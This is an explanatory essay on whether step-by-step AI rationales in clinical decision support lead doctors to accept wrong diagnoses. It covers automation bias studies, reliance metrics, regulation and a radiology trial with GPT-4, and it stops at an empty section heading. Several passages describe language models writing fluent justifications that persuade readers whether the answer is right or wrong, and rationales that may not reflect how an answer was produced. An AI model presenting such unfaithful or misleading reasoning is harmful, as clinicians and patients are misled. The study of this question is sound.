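# Do step-by-step AI rationales make clinicians rely too much on wrong answers?

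## Overreliance and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors and nurses on diagnosis and treatment. Older systems mostly produced short outputs, such as alerts or risk scores. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, usually add written reasons to the answer, often as numbered steps. Researchers disagree about the effect of these reasons. They may help clinicians notice that an answer is wrong, or they may make a wrong answer more convincing. It is also possible that a wrong answer causes harm whether or not reasons come with it.

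In an invented case, a 29-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain in her chest when she breathes in. The doctor types in the findings, and the screen shows a diagnosis of panic attack followed by five steps. The first four are that she is young and has no heart disease, her lungs sound clear, she is breathing fast, and she has had panic attacks before. The fifth is that these findings together fit a panic attack better than a disease of the heart or lungs. The diagnosis is wrong because she has a blood clot in her lung. Her notes also record a swollen calf and a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of clots, but neither appears in the five steps. Checking the first four steps against the notes will reveal no errors because they are all true, but the doctor may find the clot by asking what is missing from the list.

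How much the doctor can learn from the five steps depends partly on how they were produced. A program can produce an answer first and then generate a justification for it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used explanations of this sort in a fact-checking experiment. They had a language model judge whether a claim was true and instructed it to explain the verdict by referring to the documents it had received. A model can follow that instruction just as easily when its verdict is wrong. Many newer models also generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Some products display the whole trace, and others display only a summary, which may omit a doubt or a false start that the trace contained.

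A justification, a trace and a summary can look the same on a screen. "Rationale" here means any written reasons shown with an AI answer, whatever produced them. "Faithfulness" is how closely a rationale reflects the process that produced the answer.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" predates language models. It comes from aviation research and means the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, described an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six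 that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. Skitka called these omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, obeying an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions even though the gauges or the map contradicted the aid, and 23% obeyed all six. They underestimated the accuracy of the aid's instructions, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Overall, they still did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the other students. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which credits the work to Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, presented the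 missed events as a warning about cockpit design.

A doctor who sends the woman with the clot home makes a commission error. Skitka considered two possible causes of such errors. People might stop looking for other information once the machine has given an instruction, or they might see contrary information and give it too little weight. A written rationale could plausibly make either more likely, since the doctor might read it instead of the notes or take from it a reason to dismiss the swollen calf. It could also make both less likely if the doctor reads the steps as a list of things to check.

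Clinicians were accepting wrong advice from computers well before language models. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* summarises an early study of a computerised diagnostic system, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) counts a more recent mammography experiment among the main studies of automation bias in diagnosis. An electrocardiogram readout gives little or no argument for its reading, so some deference to wrong advice occurs even without a rationale. The question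 is whether adding a rationale increases or reduces that deference.

### Counting reliance case by case

Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Warren and colleagues give the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting advice that is correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

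These definitions don't distinguish doctors who were misled by wrong advice from those who would have made the same mistake without it. If a doctor would have wrongly diagnosed a panic attack anyway, and then agrees with an AI that gives the same diagnosis, the doctor has accepted wrong advice, but the advice has changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's, and then letting them revise. This order is called human-first. In an AI-first design, people see the advice before they give any answer.

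With an answer before and an answer after, one can set aside every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and look only at the disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from them:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

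Both rates range from 0 to 1, with 1 being ideal. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse, so neither rate is very informative alone. The rate of harmful reversals, in which a person gives up a right answer for a wrong one, is 1 minus RSR.

Clinicians do not always defer to AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists kept their correct answer against wrong AI advice in 85.6% of cases (RSR, 487 of 569), but switched from a wrong answer to correct AI advice in only 10.04% (RAIR, 139 of 1,384). Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found much more switching when they measured the same two rates among physicians reading AI answers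 with citations.

Researchers have not settled on this framework. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten counted any final agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or hurt the person's decision. Rates of "overreliance" from two papers can therefore measure different things. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, which is a reason to be careful about applying any of these figures to hospitals.

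Cruder measures are also common. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200 and the doctor settles on 150, the weight of advice is (150 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.5. The weight of advice suits drug doses, for which there may be no single right answer. But neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good, so a high score could mean sensible use of a good system or uncritical use of a bad one.

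### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

In many studies, researchers ask clinicians whether they trust the system, which is much easier than measuring reliance, but the answers are a weak guide to what people go on to do. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats trust as an attitude towards a system, which a questionnaire can capture, and reliance as a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a customer distrusts a bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

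*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's trust ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, leaving most of it unexplained.

Clinicians show the same gap, sometimes a large one. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 vignettes (short written patient cases) each. Every vignette came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense that something was wrong. They still accepted half of them (374 of 748). The true figure may be a little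 higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. A safety review based only on the trust scores would have been far more reassuring than one based on the decisions.

Clinicians' ratings of the explanations are also a poor measure of reliance. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful 86 intensive care doctors said the explanations were and how closely their prescriptions followed the advice. The same team later put eye-tracking glasses on 19 physicians in a simulated intensive care room and found that they did not spend more time looking at the explanations they rated as useful (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). A study of 19 people could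 easily miss a modest correlation, but the larger 2023 study also found no link between ratings and behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of the wider field, warns that clinicians' behaviour can change while their stated trust and confidence stay the same.

Confidence is measured separately, by calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Doctors who are 90% sure of their diagnoses are well calibrated if about nine in ten of those diagnoses are correct. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians got 62.5% of cases right when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy, and it was somewhat higher with the AI than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A confident clinician has less reason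 to order another test or ask a colleague, so poor calibration can leave a wrong answer uncorrected.

### One hundred cases

A rationale could do harm that does not show up in overall accuracy, as in this invented example. Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 cases right and clinicians working alone get 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 10. The clinicians answer first, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer. For simplicity, assume that they keep their first answer in the cases where both were right or both were wrong.

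| Who is right at the start | Cases | Right at the end, answer alone | Right at the end, with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Final accuracy is 80% with or without the rationale, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would miss that the rationale changed the final diagnosis for four patients. RAIR rose from 70% to 80%, as two more patients got a correct diagnosis because their clinician took the AI's advice. RSR fell from 60% to 40%, as harmful reversals rose from four to six and two more patients lost a correct diagnosis that their clinician had already made.

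The choice of measure also changes how large the increase in overreliance looks. Overreliance rises from 70% (14 of 20 cases) to 80% (16 of 20) if it means ending up wrong when the AI is wrong, but from 40% to 60% if it means giving up a right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter target, under which the person and the AI together should do better than either would alone. If clinicians keep their answers whenever they initially agree with the AI, the team beats the AI only when the clinicians correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting its good advice. In the example, the two numbers are equal in both conditions, at six each with the answer alone and four each with the rationale, so the team does only as well, on average, as the AI would by itself.

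Experiments have found similar shifts, though not always so evenly balanced. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower for people who saw explanations containing examples than for people who saw no explanation. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with those explanations than with ones that only listed the features behind the AI's answer. The intervals are wide, and the two differences can't be subtracted from each other because they use different baselines.

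The trade-off is also not inevitable. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants saw the AI's verdict either alone or with the words that most influenced it highlighted. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, while RSR fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change well within chance. Trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour. However, highlighted words are very different from a five-step argument, and people are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews.

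### The comparison that isolates a rationale

Most trials of clinical AI compare clinicians who have the system with clinicians who do not. Sánchez describes one in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Such a trial can help someone decide whether to buy the system, but it cannot show whether the rationales helped, hurt or had no effect, because the doctors who had the model received the rationales and answers together.

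To test whether rationales increase overreliance, researchers need to compare people who see a rationale with people who see only the answer, on cases where the AI is wrong. They should randomly assign people to the two groups and show both groups the same cases and AI answers. They also need to include enough wrong answers for a separate analysis, and to report its results.

In a 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with doses for the same patients without advice. A recommendation with an explanation, in this case a simple display of which patient variables had mattered most, shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The AI's advice therefore had a large effect, but adding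 an explanation made almost no difference. The experiment could not measure overreliance because sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer. It could show how far the advice moved the doctors, but not whether it moved them into error.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how people responded to wrong advice separately from their overall appropriate reliance. Adding natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and by 3.8 with another, but the gain did not come from catching more errors. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the uncertainty around it allows for either a modest harm or a modest benefit.

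RAIR and RSR depend on the human-first order, which can itself change how much people rely on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues note that someone who has already worked through a case may stick to their first answer, and that committing to an answer may itself reduce overreliance. A doctor who opens a record and finds the AI's diagnosis already there does not have that protection. AI-first experiments are closer to that situation, and although they cannot yield RAIR or RSR, they can still isolate the effect of a rationale. If participants are randomly assigned to see the rationale or not, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would have been right unaided, so a difference in final accuracy on the wrong-advice cases can be attributed to the rationale.

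Results for right and wrong advice then have to be put back together, because a rationale could easily help with one and hurt with the other. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, then:

Net effect of adding a rationale = p × (accuracy change when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy change when it is wrong)

In the 100 cases, accuracy with the rationale rose from 74 of 80 to 76 of 80 when the AI was right, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, it fell from 6 of 20 to 4 of 20, a loss of 10 points. Because the AI was right in 80% of cases, the net effect on overall accuracy is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10, which is zero. If the same two changes held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the rationale would add 1.25 points to overall accuracy, and for one that was right half the time it would subtract 3.75.

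Experimenters usually include far more wrong answers than a working system would produce, since otherwise they would have too few to study. The AI was wrong in half the hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues showed and in 11 of the 21 vignettes that Choudhury and colleagues used. Pooled accuracy from such an experiment poorly predicts accuracy in a hospital, but the formula allows a correction with a realistic p. The correction is rough because the accuracy changes may also depend on p. People may grow wary of an AI if they often catch its errors and stop checking it if they rarely do.

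The value of p should also be specific to the kind of patient at hand, because a system that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on rare diseases. The formula treats all errors alike, counting a missed clot in the emergency department the same as an unnecessary scan. A hospital would have to weight errors by the harm they cause before it could conclude that a net effect of zero is harmless.

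## The view that written reasoning helps clinicians catch errors

The case for showing reasons is that they are easier to check than a bare answer. If the screen in the emergency department shows only "panic attack", the doctor can check it only by working out the diagnosis again. With written steps, the doctor can check each one separately. Suppose one step listed the woman's oxygen level as normal when her chart recorded 89%, or listed clear lungs as ruling out a clot. A competent doctor could see in seconds that the first contradicts the chart or that the second contradicts medical knowledge. The answer would then have less support, and the doctor would have a reason to order a scan.

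Written reasoning can help clinicians catch errors only if errors in the answer show up in the steps and clinicians read the steps closely enough to notice them.

### Cheaper checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to explain why experiments on AI explanations had given such mixed results. Fok and Weld theorize that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Most researchers in the field had instead been working on how to describe the AI's decision process accurately.

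Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes. With no explanation, the person must solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding a path. Someone who can check answers this quickly can accept the good ones and work on the bad ones, so the person and the AI together can do better than either one alone, even if the AI is the less accurate of the two. The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a line that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, and the maze may still have another path.

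Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In all five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have added nothing. The match between theory and results is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already known.

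Four of the five successes involved written rationales, which gives the optimistic view some support. But all four were question-answering tasks, and a single sentence from a trusted source can settle some questions of that kind. For example, an AI asked where Einstein was born can cite the sentence that names Ulm. Few diagnoses can be checked this way, and Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not allow verification. They were referring to displays of the features that most influenced the AI, much like the one Nagendran and colleagues showed to intensive care doctors. A language model's written steps can give the reader more to check than such a display, because they can state facts about the patient or rules of medicine that the reader can look up.

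Even so, Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations often fail to help. An AI can support a wrong answer with credible reasoning, as in the panic attack case. It can also support a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and a careful reader who finds the flaw may then reject the answer.

They also describe a harder maze with three exits, where the task is to pick the nearest. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit would help little, because the person would still have to find and measure the paths to the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to all three would help. Diagnosis resembles this maze because a doctor wants to know which disease fits best. A rationale that lists five points in favour of a panic attack leaves the other possible diagnoses unexamined.

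Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects reliance on it. They argue that people choose, perhaps without much thought, between doing the task themselves, checking the AI and simply accepting its answer. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will just accept the answer. On this account, earlier experiments had disappointing results because the explanations saved hardly any work. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, the AI's explanation took about as much effort to read as the passage.

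In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted wrong answers less often with an explanation, and explanations that were easier to follow had a larger effect. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and explanations for hard mazes.

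As a hypothetical example, suppose that redoing a diagnosis takes ten minutes, comparing the AI's steps with the notes takes two, and the AI is wrong in one case out of ten. A doctor who redoes every diagnosis spends 100 minutes for each error found. A doctor who checks the steps spends only 20, provided that every wrong answer comes with a visibly wrong step. If only a quarter of them do, checking takes 80 minutes per error found and saves little time. If the AI is wrong in only one case out of 50, checking takes 100 minutes per error found even when every error is visible in the steps, and a busy doctor may stop reading them.

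Mistakes matter much more in medicine than in a maze, which should make checking more worthwhile, but doctors also have less time to check than people solving mazes online. The maze studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance under the right conditions, but not whether a written diagnosis meets those conditions.

### Independent review in law

In 2016, the US Congress wrote a version of this idea into the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the two resulting categories as "device" software, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and "non-device" software, which it does not.

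To count as non-device, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

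The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The agency recommends that developers state who the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. It also recommends that they show how the logic applied to the particular patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline, and flag missing or unexpected data. To avoid overload, it recommends putting the most relevant information first.

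The FDA recommends much more than a list of reasons. It wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". A fluent five-step argument for a panic attack that leaves out the swollen calf would not satisfy this guidance.

The agency also does not think that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation when they have to act at once. It argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack the time to consider other information, and it cites one 2004 conference paper for this claim. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours fails the fourth criterion for this reason. A tool for diagnosing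 sudden breathlessness in an emergency department would probably fail it too, however good its written reasons.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but the criterion's wording does not require them to show that doctors reject a wrong recommendation when given the basis for it.

European law relies on a similar assumption. Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Neither article requires a step-by-step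 rationale.

These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI-enabled medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules, but the rules will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amended law also allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where product legislation already gives equivalent protection, so the duties on medical AI could still change before 2028.

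### A trial with 101 radiologists

American and European legislators have assumed that professionals are better able to reject a bad recommendation when they can see its basis. The best direct evidence for this assumption in medicine comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026).

In November and December 2025, the researchers ran an online experiment with 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words and had no time limit.

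The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best models by then. The prompts differed by only a few words. For the "standard output", the researchers told GPT-4 only to diagnose the patient. For the second format, they told it to list and explain possible diagnoses, and it gave five in order of likelihood. For the third, they told it to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. They did not correct its mistakes in any of the three formats.

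One case involved a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many growths in her liver and bones. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, which had spread. The step-by-step output named metastatic ocular melanoma in its first sentence and then justified that answer with six points, such as the scan findings and the history of blindness. Whether those points reflect how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

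Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard output (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw ranked lists (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the standard output nor the ranked list improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount compared with no AI.

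Spitzer and colleagues also measured adherence, meaning how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's. They reported it separately for right and wrong diagnoses and for right and wrong explanations, so most entries below are ranges.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Adherence to right diagnoses | Adherence to wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
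| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors in the model's output. If they are right, this strongly supports the optimistic view. Their conclusion fits well with the finding that radiologists given step-by-step explanations followed right diagnoses more often, and wrong ones much less often, than those given the ranked list.

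### Did the steps expose the wrong answers?

The comparison with the standard output fits this view much less well. If the steps had exposed errors, radiologists who saw them should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses than radiologists who got the standard output, but they did not. The percentages and group sizes imply that the step-by-step group adopted the wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 assessments (30.4%), and the standard-output group in 34 of 120 (28.3%).

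The whole 7.2-point advantage came from cases where GPT-4 was right. Radiologists in the step-by-step group received a correct diagnosis and gave it as their own in about 340 of 460 assessments (73.9%), compared with about 320 of 480 (66.7%) in the standard-output group. Cases where GPT-4 was wrong contributed about the same number of correct diagnoses per hundred assessments in each group.

Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when prompted to explain its answers, and 15 otherwise. The rest arose because radiologists followed its correct answers slightly more often. Both benefit patients, and the first is a good reason to prompt a model this way, but neither involves a doctor catching an error.

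The step-by-step group, however, saw four wrong diagnoses, while the standard-output group saw five. The same contribution from fewer wrong cases could mean that the step-by-step group was somewhat better at reaching the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong. Any such success was limited. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below 80%. It must therefore have made fewer than 28 correct diagnoses in the 92 assessments where the AI was wrong. Radiologists avoided the AI's mistake in about 70% of those assessments, but mostly gave a different wrong diagnosis.

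The result also falls short of what Fok and Weld's theory predicts. If the radiologists could check GPT-4's explanations, they and GPT-4 together should have outperformed GPT-4 alone.

Another finding casts doubt on whether the radiologists judged answers by their steps. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, they adopted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when both were right. If they had been checking the steps, faulty ones should have made them more hesitant. With the other two formats, they adopted right diagnoses 9 to 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was wrong, though differences between the cases may explain this. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on adherence.

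Some faulty steps could also mislead an expert. In the melanoma example that Spitzer and colleagues print, one of the six points is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the text under it records only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. The case description gives no result from that tissue, so nothing had been confirmed. A radiologist who read the step closely would have had good reason to distrust it, but the diagnosis was correct, so rejecting it for that reason would have been a mistake.

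Differences in GPT-4's accuracy could have distorted the comparison, so in one analysis the researchers adjusted statistically for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the standard-output group. This is the best evidence in the paper that the format itself helped, but it does not show that the format helped radiologists catch errors. They may have found right answers more convincing when the steps accompanied them.

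In the other analysis, Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with ranked lists and apparently 89.6% with the standard output, for which the paper prints two conflicting figures. They point out that this analysis drops cases in which AI support made more of a difference, and so might hide a real benefit. The percentages also imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained. An analysis that small could easily miss an effect, so it is only weak evidence against their interpretation.

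Other adjustments weakened the result but did not reverse it. The advantage over the standard output was significant only at the looser 10% level after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and background, and it shrank to 2.5 points after adjusting for decision time and text length.

The trial was too small to show whether step-by-step explanations increase or reduce overreliance on wrong answers. Only 23 radiologists saw these explanations, and only four of the explanations led to a wrong diagnosis. Even if every assessment were independent, the 2-point difference in adherence to wrong diagnoses would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The true margin is wider because the same people judged the same few cases. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate effect in either direction. An experiment with medical students produced the opposite result.

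The design also lacks a true answer-alone condition. Spitzer and colleagues describe the standard output as a diagnosis with no explanation or a very brief one, but it averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations. In the melanoma case, it cited the mass in the eye, the history of blindness and the growths elsewhere before it named a likely cancer. The trial therefore compares longer rationales with shorter ones, and an answer with no reasons might have done better or worse than both.

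Finally, the radiologists did not commit to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so RAIR and RSR are unavailable.

The trial supports a more modest claim. GPT-4 gave radiologists better advice when asked to explain itself step by step. They followed the good advice at a high rate, and were no more willing to follow bad advice than when GPT-4 gave a short answer. A hospital might reasonably choose the step-by-step format for these reasons, but it should not rely on the steps to protect against the model's mistakes.

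### Why a ranked list might narrow the search

The ranked list did much worse on wrong answers. When the diagnosis at the top was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own 63.3% of the time if its explanation was right and 80.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong too. One would expect a list from an AI to help prevent this, because doctors learn to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, so that they don't settle too early on one.

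Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list restricts which diagnoses a doctor considers. They draw on 1978 research by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein on fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. People judging such a diagram can fail to notice that branches are missing. Similarly, a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the doctor chooses among them without asking whether the right one is missing. A single diagnosis with its reasons does not give that impression, so a doctor who finds that it fits poorly can consider any alternative.

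The melanoma case shows how this might happen. The list that Spitzer and colleagues print contains metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma. Metastatic carcinoma comes first because it explains the growths in the liver and bones, and it fits better than the other four. A radiologist who carefully compares the five will therefore pick it without having compared it with melanoma.

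This can only be part of the explanation. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, but in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list. If radiologists still chose the first diagnosis, either the ranking influenced them or they found the case hard and would have made the same choice without GPT-4.

The researchers also contrast the transparent reasoning of the step-by-step format with a list that lacks explicit reasoning for each option, but their own example list gives reasons for or against all five diagnoses. The lists were also slightly longer on average than the step-by-step explanations. The reasons may even have been part of the problem, because arguments against four diagnoses can make the fifth look as if it has been properly tested.

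GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of the gap may come from the cases rather than the format. Only an unusual set of cases would explain all of a gap this large, but a trial that showed the same wrong diagnosis in every format would be a much better test.

The finding also complicates the theory of verifiability. Fok and Weld expected that drawing a path to all three exits of a maze would help, and a list of diagnoses with reasons for each looks similar. But the maze has only three exits, and anyone can measure the paths to them. A doctor has no comparable way to measure one diagnosis against another, and the right one may not be on the list.

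US regulators have treated a list of diagnoses as safer than a single one. Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a prioritised list of diagnostic options as support for a professional's judgement. Software that gives one specific diagnosis fails the criterion, although the agency does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the radiology trial, however, doctors who received a list adopted wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as those given a single diagnosis.

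## The view that a fluent rationale persuades whether the answer is right or wrong

On this view, a written argument makes people more willing to accept whatever answer it supports, which helps when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed GPT-4's right diagnoses just as readily when the step-by-step explanation was faulty as when it was sound, which one would expect if they simply found the steps persuasive.

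The view depends partly on how language models write. A model generates reasons that fit its answer, and it has no separate way of knowing whether that answer is right. For a woman with sudden breathlessness, it could argue for a blood clot or a panic attack in five equally tidy steps. The view also depends on readers, who tend to take a fluent, well-organised explanation as a sign that its source knows the subject.

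Trusting a well-explained answer works fairly well when the adviser is human. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, set out the persuasion view in the most detail and tested it on medical students. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, discusses a study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch of people who gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, mainly because people who were right gave richer explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a language model's explanations don't differ in this way. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate, but a model usually writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

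A rationale should help when the AI is right, whether clinicians use it to check the answer or are merely persuaded by it. But when the AI is wrong, clinicians who use the rationale to check the answer should accept it less often than those who see the answer alone, while clinicians who are merely persuaded should accept it more often.

### The experiment with 257 medical students

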